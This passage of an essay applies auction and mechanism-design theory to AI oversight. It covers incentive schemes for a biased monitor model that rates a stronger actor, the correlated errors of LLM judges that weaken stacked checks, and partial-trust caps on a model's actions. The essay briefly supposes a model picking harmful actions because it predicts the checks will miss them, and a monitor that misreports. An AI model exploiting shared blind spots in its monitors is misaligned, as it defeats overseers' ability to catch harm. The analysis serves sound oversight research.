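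This standard is demanding because it covers all equilibria. Besides honest bidding, a second-price auction has equilibria in which one bidder bids very high and the others stay out, so the winner pays nothing. Brooks and Du cite an argument that bidders in repeated auctions could realistically collude this way by taking turns. So although the auction is robust to bidders' beliefs, it is not robust to collusion.

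### A reward menu for a biased monitor

Rewards can achieve more than permissions. If a model has a bias b, a reward of −2b times its action cancels the bias, so the model chooses the right action in every state. The overseer must know b to set this reward. Bergemann and colleagues suppose that a weaker AI model, the monitor, learns the bias of the stronger model, the actor, for instance by reading its written reasoning. The monitor then reports a bias, and the actor's reward is set according to that report.

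The monitor may also be biased. If its ideal action is 0.1 higher than the human's, it will understate the actor's bias by 0.1. The reward then cancels too little of that bias, and the actor chooses the state plus 0.1, which is the monitor's ideal action.

Bergemann and colleagues prevent this with a menu of rewards that leaves the monitor worse off if it lies. When the monitor reports a bias r, the actor receives −2r times its action for any action between 0 and 1. The only other actions allowed are two extreme ones, A, which is above 1, and 1 − A, which is below 0. Each extreme action carries a bonus, set so that the actor prefers A only if its preferred action, after the reward has cancelled a bias of r, is above 1, and prefers 1 − A only if that action is below 0.

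After a correct report, the actor prefers the action that matches the state, which lies between 0 and 1, so it has no reason to choose the extreme actions, A and 1 − A. If the monitor understates the bias by δ, the actor prefers the state plus δ. This exceeds 1 in the top δ of states, and there the actor chooses A. If the monitor overstates the bias, the actor chooses 1 − A in the lowest states.

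With A at 1.8, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 loses 0.01 if it reports correctly. If it understates by 0.1, its loss is zero in nine-tenths of states, but the other tenth raises its average loss to about 0.056. The overseer can set A without knowing the monitor's exact bias. If the bias is at most W in either direction, any A above 1 + W + √(W² + 2W) makes a correct report the monitor's only best choice, and the human's loss is zero. An A of 1.8 is enough for any bias up to 0.17.

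But the result also assumes that the monitor knows the actor's bias exactly. The actor's reward depends only on the report, so the actor responds the same way whether the monitor lied or made a mistake. Suppose an honest monitor underestimates the bias by 0.1. The actor's action is then 0.1 too high in nine-tenths of states and equals 1.8 in the rest. The human's average loss is about 0.081, almost as high as the 1/12 (0.083) from not using the actor. With a slightly larger error, using the actor is worse than not using it. Without the extreme actions, the same error would cause an average loss of only 0.01.

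Guarding against a more biased monitor therefore increases the loss from misreading the monitor's bias. If the overseer could be sure that the bias was at most 0.01, an extreme action of A = 1.16 would be enough, and misreading the bias by 0.1 would cause a loss of about 0.014. Raising A to 1.8 protects the human against a wider range of monitors, but makes that loss about six times as large.

### Whether the worst case is the right case

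In 2007, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely gave a worst-case argument for using dominant strategies. In their model, the seller has a prior over the bidders' values but does not know what the bidders believe about each other. They showed that under a regularity condition on the prior, no auction has higher worst-case average revenue than the best dominant-strategy auction. They allow the seller to choose among equilibria, so their worst case is less severe than Brooks and Du's.

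In one small auction, two bidders each value an object at 1 or 2, with both values equally likely, and their values match two times in three. The best auction with dominant strategies earns the seller 1.5 on average. If the bidders' beliefs match the seller's, the seller can use side bets to raise this to 5/3, the average of the higher bidder's value.

Under the beliefs that Chung and Ely use as the worst case, a bidder with value 2 correctly thinks the other bidder has value 2 with probability 2/3. A bidder with value 1 thinks the other's value is equally likely to be 1 or 2, although it is really 1 with probability 2/3.

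To collect an extra amount x from bidders with value 2, the seller has to make it more costly for them to pretend that their value is 1. It can attach a bet to reports of 1 that costs a bidder with value 2 an average of x but looks fair to a bidder with value 1. The only such bet pays the bidder 3x if the other bidder reports 1 and takes 3x if the other reports 2. By the seller's own probabilities, this bet pays bidders with value 1 an average of x. They are as common as bidders with value 2, so these payments cancel the extra revenue and the seller gains nothing on average.

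In 2017 Tilman Börgers objected, as Brooks and Du present his point, that the designer does not have to plan for a single pattern of beliefs. The designer could offer the agents more actions, so that their choices reveal their beliefs, and collect more whenever those beliefs allow it. Two mechanisms that both match the best guarantee may still perform differently in other cases. Börgers and Doug Smith had already found a voting procedure, which Carroll describes, that leaves every voter at least as well off as letting a randomly chosen voter decide, whatever the voters' preferences and beliefs, and better off for some beliefs.

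Brooks and Du reply that a mechanism with a suitable response to every pattern of beliefs would be too complicated for people to play as its designer intends. The designer could then not rely on predictions about their behaviour or on any promised gain. This objection is weaker for AI models, which can follow far more elaborate rules than a bidder can, but an overseer would still need some reason to expect the models to settle on the intended equilibrium.

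Another criticism is that the worst-case beliefs are far-fetched, since the bidders could not have reached them by updating a shared prior. Chung and Ely themselves gave an example in which a seller who can count on a shared prior does better without dominant strategies. But *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors* (Pham and Yamashita, 2023) found that if the bidders' priors can differ from the seller's by any amount, however small, the best auction with dominant strategies again has the highest guarantee.

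Small differences matter so much because a bidder updates its prior when it learns its own value. Suppose the seller thinks values are exactly 1 or 2, while the bidders think 0.99 and 1.99 are also possible. The two priors can be almost the same and still imply very different beliefs for a bidder whose value is exactly 1. In the two-bidder auction, such a bidder may be certain that the other's value is 1.99. Pham and Yamashita show that the side bets can then reduce the seller's revenue from 5/3 to zero. A bidder that is sure the other will report 2 stays out, and a bidder left alone pays nothing.

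Their conclusion depends on measuring the difference between priors before bidders learn their values. A seller who can directly limit what bidders believe afterwards may do much better, as Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta showed in 2017. For AI oversight, this means an overseer with accurate statistics on how a group of models behaves on average may still know little about what one of them believes in a particular situation.

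Brooks and Du also argue against their own criterion. Suppose one mechanism always yields 1, and another yields 2 in every information structure and equilibrium except in one case, where it yields 0. A designer who compares mechanisms by their guarantees must choose the first, even though the second is better on average if the bad case has a probability below one half.

Sometimes the criterion does not distinguish between mechanisms. In one of Brooks and Du's trading problems, an object is worth either 0 or 20 to its owner, with equal probability, and is always worth 10 more to a buyer. Both sides know that trade would benefit them. Yet under some information structures, almost no trade can occur with any mechanism that needs no outside money and leaves none over. The best guarantee is therefore zero, and a rule that forbids trade achieves it.

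Brooks said in his 2026 lecture that economists are still struggling to justify the worst case as a criterion, although it has been productive. He and Du treat it as a way to find promising designs. They advise designers to check whether the case that determines a mechanism's guarantee is plausible. If it isn't, the designer can exclude it and solve the problem again.

Such exclusions are especially important when agents cannot refuse to take part, as with taxes or voting. The worst case is then that the agents know nothing, so the designer can guarantee no more than it would get by ignoring them. An AI model usually cannot refuse either, so to guarantee any benefit from using one, an overseer must assume that the model knows something useful.

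An overseer can rule out cases without a prior. In the worked example, evidence that ruled out any bias above 1/4 would let the overseer raise the cautious cap from 1/2 to 3/4 and cut its worst-case loss from 1/12 to 1/24.

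## The case for doing without the knowledge at a bounded cost

An overseer that plans for the worst plausible case can do much worse than necessary in the others. Computer scientists who study auctions often look instead for a prior-independent mechanism, which is designed without knowing the distribution of bidders' values, and ask how large a fraction of the optimum it can guarantee. If the fraction is high, the designer would gain little by learning the distribution.

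Hartline (2013), in *Prior-independent Approximation*, gives two reasons a designer might want such a mechanism. First, some markets are too small to learn from. Perhaps five organizations in the world buy spacecraft, so a seller that interviewed all of them would have only five data points. Second, designers cannot always rebuild a mechanism for each use. The internet's routing protocol carries email, web pages and video, and nobody could install a new protocol each time the mix changed. An overseer of AI models has both problems, because it sees few models and developers often replace them.

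### One more bidder

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, compared knowledge of the bidders with competition among them. They proved that a seller earns at least as much from a second-price auction with one extra bidder and no reserve price as from the optimal auction without that bidder. The proof assumes that the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, meaning one where the virtual value rises with the value.

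If bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, a seller with two bidders and the optimal reserve price of 1/2 earns 5/12 on average. With three bidders and no reserve, the winner pays the second-highest value, which averages 1/2. The seller therefore earns more by adding a third bidder than by setting the optimal reserve, and doesn't need to know the distribution to do so.

Hartline gives a short proof, which starts with a seller who has n + 1 bidders and must always sell the item. The seller can run the optimal auction among n of them and, if the item doesn't sell, give it to the last bidder for free. This earns the optimal revenue from n bidders. An auction's average revenue equals the winner's average virtual value, so the best auction that always sells gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value. When the bidders are alike and the distribution is regular, that is the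 bidder with the highest value, who also wins a second-price auction. The second-price auction with n + 1 bidders therefore earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n.

Bulow and Klemperer concluded that sellers often gain more by attracting bidders than by collecting information and calculating the best mechanism. They applied this to Paramount's 1993 agreement to sell itself to Viacom on terms that discouraged a rival bid from QVC. Paramount's board argued that it had negotiated a higher price in return. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, and the theorem supports their decision.

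The extra bidder must be serious, meaning that their value is at least as high as the seller's own. If the third bidder in the example is serious only with probability s, average revenue is 1/3 + s/6, and recruiting that bidder beats setting the reserve only if s is above 1/2. For a seller who starts with one bidder, the probability that the second is serious must be above 3/4.

One extra bidder is also too few when the seller has many units. Suppose the seller has n units and n bidders who each want one. It earns n/4 on average by charging 1/2 per unit. With one more bidder and no reserve, each winner pays the lowest of the n + 1 values, and total revenue is only about 1. The seller must recruit one extra bidder per unit to match the optimum.

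### What fraction a fixed auction secures

The theorem still gives a guarantee to a seller who cannot recruit another bidder. A second-price auction with n bidders earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n − 1. That auction earns at least (n − 1)/n of the optimum with all n, because each of n identical bidders contributes an equal share of the revenue on average. The second-price auction therefore earns at least half the optimum with two bidders and at least nine-tenths with ten.

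Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2015), in *Revenue maximization with a single sample*, replaced the prior with a single observation by drawing reserve prices at random from the participants' own bids. In the simplest case, a seller faces one buyer and charges a price drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's value. The revenue from each price can be plotted as a curve against the chance that the buyer accepts it. A price drawn from the distribution is equally likely to have any chance of acceptance between 0 and 1, so the average revenue is the area under the curve. For a regular distribution the curve is concave, so a triangle with a base from 0 to 1 and the same peak as the curve fits under it. The triangle's height is R, the revenue from the best price, so its area is R/2. One sample therefore secures, on average, at least half of what the seller could earn by knowing the distribution.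 For values uniform between 0 and 1, the average revenue is 1/6, two-thirds of the best possible 1/4.

Hartline shows that a reserve price set from one sample also guarantees half the optimum when the seller has several units. In such a market, one extra person can help the seller more by providing information than by competing.

Stronger guarantees require a narrower class of distributions. In *Prior-Independent Optimal Auctions*, Allouah and Besbes (2020) studied auctions with two bidders in which each bidder has a dominant strategy. If the distribution can be anything, no such auction guarantees any positive fraction of the optimum. If the distribution is regular, a second-price auction guarantees 50%, and they proved that no such auction can guarantee more than 55.6%.

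They also studied distributions with a monotone hazard rate. When a price rises steadily, the hazard rate is the rate at which bidders who are still in drop out at the current price. In this class, it never falls as the price rises. Uniform and exponential distributions qualify, but distributions with a long tail of very high values do not. For this class, a second-price auction guarantees 71.53% of the optimum, the most any auction can guarantee.

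Hartline and colleagues then found the best auction for two bidders and regular distributions, among truthful auctions whose rules do not depend on the unit of money. According to *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021), the seller should run a second-price auction about 81% of the time. Otherwise it should ask the highest bidder for about 2.45 times the second-highest bid, and keep the item if the highest bid is below that price. In the worst case, the seller earns 52.4% of what it could earn if it knew the distribution.

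To get closer, the seller has to learn about the bidders. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2019) gives the number of samples the seller needs from each bidder's distribution to come within a fraction ε of the optimum. Up to logarithmic factors, the number grows with n/ε³ for regular distributions and n/ε² for the narrower class with a monotone hazard rate. Cutting the shortfall from 10% to 1% therefore takes roughly a thousand times as many samples for regular distributions and a hundred times as many for the narrower class. These figures assume honest samples, which bidders may have reasons not to supply.

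Without any restriction on the distribution, more data may help very little. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) gives a pricing rule for a single buyer whose revenue eventually approaches the best possible for any distribution, but proves that progress can be arbitrarily slow. If some finite price is optimal, the revenue shortfall can shrink at close to one over the square root of the number of samples.

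### Further checks in place of study

In oversight, the equivalent of adding a bidder is adding another independent check instead of studying the model further. Suppose a check misses 10% of a model's harmful actions, and studying the model would let the overseer tune it to miss only 5%. The overseer could instead add a second check that is as good as the first and block whatever either one flags. If the two miss independently, only 1% of harmful actions get through. The second check adds false alarms, but it lets the overseer stop more harmful actions than tuning would, without learning anything about the model.

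Dependence has opposite effects in auctions and oversight. If bidders' values tend to be high or low together, the top two values are closer, so the winner pays closer to what the item is worth to it. Bulow and Klemperer show that this makes the extra bidder more valuable. But if two checks tend to miss the same actions, the second adds less. If their misses have a correlation of r, the share of harmful actions that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09r. This share is 4.5% at a correlation of 0.39, and above 0.44 the overseer would have done better to tune the first check than to add a second.

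Language models can easily be that similar. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, k judges with an average correlation r are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The nine models were worth about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

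The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. Their average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason in writing first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

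Part of this may come from the test, since people disagree about many of the items and some "errors" are defensible readings. But the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes on the same kinds of question. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

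These models are older than the ones developers now deploy, but there is little reason to expect better models to make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models, pairing each only with models from other developers, and also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises.

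A check may also share errors with the model it is checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same developer.

An overseer can use a different kind of check instead of another model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes replacing one judge in a panel of seven model judges with a verification signal. The number of effective votes, an average measure of independence, did not measurably change, but the panel became more accurate, and all of the gain came from close votes. Such a measure can therefore miss what a check adds. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses verification more selectively, checking a factual claim against evidence when a panel accepts it but the risk of a shared error is high.

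The verifier's independence from the builder still has to be measured. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write and test software, recommends comparing how often a verifier misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses independently planted ones. It recommends a separate comparison for each type of flaw, since a verifier may be independent of the builder on memory errors but not on the logic that controls who may access what. The comparisons also have to be repeated whenever either model changes.

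An overseer that adds checks therefore still relies on knowing how often its checks miss the same errors, rather than what the model can do or is inclined to do. This may be easier to learn, because the overseer can count shared misses without explaining them. But the count covers only the kinds of error in the test. If a model chose harmful actions because it predicted the checks would miss them, the checks would fail together even if their misses had looked independent before.

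### When one failure matters more than the average

The main objection to this approach is that a fraction of the best average performance is a poor measure when a single failure can do great harm. A seller that earns half the optimum still makes money, but an oversight scheme that prevents 90% as much harm as the best possible one may still allow the worst accident.

Choosing a cap by its ratio can even lead an overseer to the least cautious rule. In the worked example, a cap of 1 causes no loss if the model is unbiased, so any lower cap is infinitely worse as a ratio. If the model's true bias is at most 1/2, a cap of 1 never loses more than twice as much as the best cap for that bias. An overseer that wanted the best guaranteed ratio would therefore choose a cap of 1, which sets no effective limit.

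Designers can respond by bounding regret, which is the difference from the optimum rather than the ratio to it. For a cap c and a bias b, the regret compared with the best cap for that bias is

regret = (1 − c − b)²·(1 − c + 2b)/3.

If the bias can be anything from 0 to 1/2, regret is always highest at one end of that range. With a cap of 2/3, regret is the same at both ends, at 1/81, or about 0.012. The highest regret is 0.083 with a cap of 1 and 0.042 with a cap of 1/2, so 2/3 is much the best of the three by this standard. The overseer can find this cap without assigning a probability to bias, although an overseer that saw a 4/9 chance of a bias of 1/2, and otherwise expected none, would choose the same cap. But if the bias is 1/2, the overseer loses 1/81 more than it would by not using the model.

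*On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2025) applies this standard to auctions where the seller knows only that bidders' values lie between 0 and 1. Regret here is the highest bidder's value minus the seller's revenue. The best mechanism is a second-price auction with a reserve price drawn at random from a particular distribution. When values are independent and identically distributed, its worst-case regret is 0.324 with two bidders and 0.309 with three, and is at least 0.281 for any number of bidders.

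A version of Bulow and Klemperer's result holds here. A second-price auction with n bidders and the best fixed reserve has the same worst-case regret as one with n + 1 bidders and no reserve. With the random reserve, an auction with two bidders has lower worst-case regret than an auction without a reserve, however many bidders the latter has. Without a reserve, worst-case regret never falls below 0.368. Adding bidders helps so little because the worst distribution changes with the number of bidders, so that usually at most one of them has a value well above zero.

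Regret includes the full loss from a severe failure, but the overseer has to assign that loss a number. An overseer that cannot do so can bound the probability of failure instead. Kohli cites a method by Jung and colleagues that bounds the probability of disagreement with human judgement by sending cases to a human when a single model's confidence is too low.

Extra checks do not necessarily improve a bound on the probability of failure. Anunrojwong and colleagues show that if bidders' values may depend on each other in any way, extra bidders do not improve the seller's guarantee, because all the value may belong to one bidder whom the seller cannot identify in advance. Likewise, two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions may miss the same 10%. An overseer that knows nothing about how their misses overlap can guarantee only that at most 10% get through, which the first check already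 guaranteed.

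## The case for relying on knowledge with a limit on the loss

An overseer can also adjust its rules partway to fit its belief about a model, after deciding how much it is prepared to lose if the belief is wrong. In the worked example, it would set the cap between 1/2, the choice for the worst case, and 1, the choice for a model it believes to be unbiased.

Computer scientists study such compromises as mechanism design with predictions. The designer starts with a prediction, possibly a very wrong one, about what the agents know, perhaps from a machine-learning system trained on past cases. A mechanism's consistency is its performance when the prediction is right, and its robustness is its performance however wrong the prediction is. Both are usually ratios to the best result a fully informed designer could achieve. A mechanism that ignores the prediction has the same guarantee in both cases,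 while one that always follows it may be perfect when the prediction is right but have no limit on its loss when the prediction is wrong.

### Giving a prediction votes

Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, work this out for a planner who has to place a facility, such as a library, on a map. Each resident wants it close to home. The planner wants to minimize the average distance but has to ask the residents where they live.

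Without a prediction, the planner can put the library at the median of the reported east–west positions and the median of the reported north–south positions. A resident who lives west of the median can shift it only by claiming to live east of it, which moves the library further away, so lying doesn't help. The average distance is at most √2, or about 1.41, times the minimum. No other deterministic mechanism that is truthful and treats residents alike has a better guarantee.

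The prediction is a single point, a guess at the best location. The planner chooses a confidence c, at least 0 and below 1, and adds cn copies of that point to the n reports before taking the medians. In effect, the prediction gets cn votes. Residents still gain nothing by lying, because these votes don't depend on what they report. As a multiple of the minimum average distance, the guarantees are

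consistency = √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c) and robustness = √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c).

| Confidence c | Prediction right | Prediction arbitrarily wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.001 | 19.0 |

The 3.16 figure comes from cases like the following. Of 80 residents, 60 live together 1 km north of the predicted point, ten live a third of a kilometre west of it and ten live the same distance east. With c at 1/2, the planner adds 40 copies of the prediction. Of the resulting 120 points, 60 are 1 km north of the prediction and 60 are level with it. If the planner breaks ties by choosing the more southerly point, the library goes at the predicted point and residents travel 0.83 km on average. Without the prediction, the medians would have put the library where the 60 live, and the average would have been 0.26 km.

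Agrawal and colleagues prove that no deterministic, truthful mechanism that treats residents alike can offer a better combination than these. The trade-off also gets worse as confidence rises. Raising confidence from 0 to 0.1 improves the first figure by 0.12 and worsens the second by 0.16, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the first by only 0.05 and worsens the second by almost 16.

The damage from moderate errors is also bounded. If the prediction misses the best location by η times the minimum average distance, the planner's multiple is at most the consistency figure plus η. With c at 1/2, trusting the prediction therefore beats the 1.41 guarantee whenever η is below 0.36.

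The risk of trusting a prediction depends on the planner's goal. If everyone lives along one street and the planner wants to minimize the longest distance anyone travels, it can build at the predicted point, or at the nearest home if that point lies beyond all the homes. The longest distance is then the minimum possible if the prediction is right, and never more than twice the minimum if it is wrong. Two is also the best guarantee without a prediction, so using the prediction doesn't weaken the guarantee. In two dimensions, the corresponding rule raises the worst case from 2 to 2.41 times the minimum. Any mechanism of this kind that improves on 2 when the prediction is right has a worst case of at least 2.41, so a planner gains nothing there by trusting the prediction only a little.

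### The price of a perfect result

In some problems, a designer who insists on the best possible result when the prediction is right cannot limit the damage when it is wrong. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions*, consider a planner who divides jobs among n machines and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Only a machine's owner knows how long that machine would take to do each job. Without a prediction, the best guarantee a deterministic truthful mechanism can give is a finishing time of at most n times the minimum.

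A planner with a prediction of all the processing times can give every machine a handicap for every job, and assign each job to the machine whose report is lowest after the handicap. Chan and colleagues found the exact trade-off for mechanisms of this type. If the finishing time must be within C times the minimum when the prediction is right, the best guarantee when it is wrong is a multiple of the minimum equal to the larger of n and (n − 1)·C/(C − 1), where n is the number of machines. With ten machines, that multiple is 12 for C = 4, 18 for C = 2 and 99 for C = 1.1. If C = 1, the finishing time has no guaranteed limit when the prediction is wrong, and this result for C = 1 holds for every deterministic truthful mechanism.

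A planner who expects small errors in the predicted times can adjust the handicaps to allow for them. With ten machines and C = 2, allowing for errors of up to a factor of 1.2 keeps the finishing time within 2.88 times the minimum when errors are no larger than that, but raises the limit for arbitrary errors from 18 to about 25 times the minimum.

### Guarding against nearby priors

A designer who expects its prior to be roughly right can protect itself against every prior within a set distance of its own. *Robust monopoly pricing* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2011) analyses a seller who knows only that the true distribution of demand is close to a given model. Whether the seller maximizes its lowest payoff or minimizes its highest regret, it charges less than it would if it trusted the model.

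In a simplified case, a seller models buyers' values as uniform between 0 and 1. The best price is then 1/2, which earns 0.25 on average. If every buyer's value might be up to 0.1 lower than the model implies, a price x sells with a probability of at least 0.9 − x, and a price of 0.45 guarantees the highest average revenue. That price earns 0.2475 if the model is right, slightly less than the 0.25 from a price of 1/2. If all values are 0.1 lower, it earns 0.2025, while a price of 1/2 earns 0.2.

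Little is at stake here because the values in the model already vary widely. But a seller that was sure the value was 1 would charge 1, and would sell nothing if the value turned out to be 0.99. By charging 0.9, it would give up a tenth of its revenue but still make the sale if the value were as low as 0.9.

This method gives no guarantee for priors that are not close to the assumed one, and the designer has to decide what counts as close. In the worked example, an overseer that believes the bias is 0 might guard against any bias up to 0.1, which requires a cap of 0.9. Or it might guard against a 10% chance that the bias is 1/2, which requires a cap of about 0.84. If the bias is in fact 1/2, the cap of 0.9 leads to a loss of 0.142, far above the loss of 0.083 from not using the model.

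### Letting the prior choose among the safest rules

Several mechanisms often share the best guarantee, and a prior can help choose among them without weakening it. *Robust Procurement Design* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2025) proposes a procedure in which a buyer first lists every mechanism with the highest guarantee across all the models it considers plausible. The buyer then picks the one with the best average result under the model it believes.

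Suppose a buyer can buy fractions of a unit of a good, and its value for an additional unit starts at $10 and falls steadily by $1 per unit bought. The seller's cost per unit is between $2 and $6, and only the seller knows it. Under the buyer's model, every cost in this range is equally likely. A buyer that fully trusts the model should buy 12 − 2k units from a seller with cost k, which is 8 units at a cost of $2 and none at $6. It buys less than the efficient amount from high-cost sellers because this reduces what it has to pay low-cost sellers to keep them from claiming high costs. Myerson's seller sets a reserve price for the same reason.

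If most sellers turn out to be expensive, this buyer gets almost nothing. The best guarantee it could have is $8, which is the surplus from buying 4 units, the efficient amount at the highest cost, for $24. A buyer could offer every seller that one contract. Mishra and colleagues show that, when the buyer is unsure only about costs, it does better to keep the schedule it would use if it trusted the model and add a floor of 4 units. The guarantee is still $8, but the buyer now also benefits from cheap sellers. (Bank regulators also use a floor, to limit how far banks' own risk models can reduce the capital they must hold.)

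| Rule | Average surplus if the model is right | Guaranteed surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model, no floor | $10.67 | $0 |
| Floor of 2 units | $10.50 | $6 |
| Floor of 4 units | $9.33 | $8 |
| One contract, 4 units for $24 | $8.00 | $8 |

With the floor of 4, the buyer gives up $1.33 on average if its model is right. The procedure requires this however strong the evidence for the model is, because it allows no reduction in the guarantee in exchange for a better average. It also treats all plausible models alike in computing the guarantee, so a barely plausible one can determine the floor. Mishra and colleagues therefore also consider looser lists, which include every mechanism that keeps some fraction of the best guarantee. In the example, a buyer who accepts three-quarters of the guarantee can lower the floor to 2 units, which recovers $1.17 of the $1.33.

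### A cap of 3/4

The strict version of this procedure would not help the overseer in the worked example. Only one cap, 1/2, has the best guarantee, so the overseer's belief about the model would not affect the cap. To use that belief, the overseer has to accept a somewhat weaker guarantee.

With a cap of 3/4, the loss is (1/4)³/3 = 1/192 if the model is unbiased and 3/16 + 1/192 − 1/12 = 7/64 if the bias is 1/2. The table compares this cap with others. In the last two columns, the starting point is a cap of 1/2 and full tuning is a cap of 1.

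| Cap | Loss if bias is 0 | Loss if bias is 1/2 | Share of the gain from full tuning | Share of the added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.088 | 49% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 0.005 | 0.109 | 87.5% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.0003 | 0.142 | 99% | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 100% | 100% |

A cap of 3/4 thus achieves seven-eighths of the gain from full tuning while risking less than a third of the extra loss. But the overseer's worst-case loss is now above 1/12, so it may end up worse off than if it had not used the model. The limit of 7/64 also assumes that the bias is at most 1/2. A model with a bias of 3/4 or more would take the action 3/4 in every state, and the loss would be 7/48, or about 0.146. With a cap of 1, a large enough bias would lead to a loss of 1/3.

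The trade is this favourable because the loss changes smoothly with the cap. If the model has a bias of 1/2, the loss is lowest at a cap of 1/2, and a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so raising the cap slightly from there does almost no harm. If the model is unbiased, the same increase helps a lot, because a cap of 1/2 blocks the right action in half of all states. Near a cap of 1 this reverses, and going from 0.9 to 1 adds less than 1% of the gain but 30% of the exposure.

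### Where partial trust buys less

The trade-off between gain and exposure is worse in other problems. For example, an overseer may have to decide whether to grant a permission that cannot be granted in part, such as internet access. It could grant access in a randomly chosen half of cases, but this would halve both the gain and the exposure.

Selling an item to a buyer who values it at between 1 and 100 is similar. The random price described earlier guarantees 18% of the buyer's value. *Randomized learning-augmented auctions with revenue guarantees* (Caragiannis and Kalantzis, 2024) gives the exact condition for combining such a guarantee with a prediction of the highest value. If the prediction is 50, a seller who wants half the value when the prediction is right can still guarantee 12.8% when it is wrong. A seller who wants 80% can guarantee 5.1%. Over this range, each further ten percentage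 points when the prediction is right lowers the guarantee when it is wrong by about 2.6 points, so no level of trust offers a clearly better tradeoff than the others.

The guarantees can be better when the designer can test the prediction. *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2023) studies the sale of one item to bidders who come and go in random order. The seller watches some of them leave, then for a while sells only to a bidder whose value is at least the predicted maximum, and finally offers the item at the highest value seen so far. The seller can secure a share α of the highest value if the prediction is right, and (1 − α²)/4 of the second-highest if it is wrong. When α is 1/2, the shares are 1/2 and 3/16, so a seller with a wrong prediction still gets three-quarters of the 1/4 it could guarantee without one. When α is 1, the seller posts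 the predicted value as its price and earns nothing if that is even slightly too high.

Sometimes this drop is unavoidable. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who predicts how much traffic there will be and adds delays to certain roads so that drivers spread out better. Suppose each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, and not all traffic shares one origin and one destination. Then, if a mechanism makes traffic optimal under a correct prediction, an arbitrarily small error in the prediction is enough to bring back the full inefficiency the planner started with.

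The kind of knowledge matters too. Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis (2026), in *Knowing Who, Not How Much*, study a planner who wants to give an item to the person who values it most, when whatever people give up to get it is wasted, like time in a queue. Knowing who that person is helps the planner get within a constant factor of the ideal result, but knowing exactly how much they value the item does not. Even with a prediction of who it is, though, the deterministic mechanisms they propose do no better than choosing at random whether to follow the prediction or ignore it.

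### Who decides how much to trust

None of these methods determines how confident a designer should be. Agrawal and colleagues leave c to the planner and describe their mechanisms as a menu. They prove that the menu omits no better mechanism, but the proof gives no reason to choose one mechanism on it over another. Bergemann and Schlag's seller needs to know how far the truth may be from its model, and the buyer in the procurement problem needs to know which models are plausible.

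The Bayesian objection to the cautious cap applies here too. A cap of 3/4 is the best choice for an overseer that thinks there is a 1/4 chance of a bias of 1/2 and a 3/4 chance of no bias, so an overseer that can defend this cap could just as well state those probabilities.

Agrawal and colleagues partly answer this with their bound for moderate errors. A planner who sets c to 1/2 can check whether past predictions missed by less than 0.36 times the minimum average distance, which is easier than judging whether to be half confident. This works only if the new case resembles the past ones.

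Mishra, Patil and Pavan offer another answer, in which the limit comes from outside the designer's beliefs. A supervisor may approve a contract only if it guarantees a satisfactory result. In the revised version of their paper (2026), they compare this rule to a practice in the oil and gas industry, where senior managers commonly require a project to remain viable at oil prices well below current ones.

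An overseer could follow the same kind of rule. If whoever is responsible for the deployment will accept a loss of at most 7/64, the cap cannot go above 3/4. The overseer then chooses 3/4 whether it estimates the chance of bias at 5% or 20%, and chooses a lower cap only if its estimate is above 25%. Someone still has to decide what loss is acceptable, but that depends on the task and its stakes, which people can often judge better than a model's aims.

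In the worked example, a rough estimate of the chance of bias is good enough. A cap of 3/4 has a lower average loss than a cap of either 1/2 or 1 whenever that chance is between 1/12 and 7/12. This tolerance comes from the same smooth curve that makes the trade favourable. Where gain and exposure rise in proportion, as with internet access, one of the two extremes always has the best average result, and the overseer needs the probability to know which.

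## How much oversight gains from knowing the model

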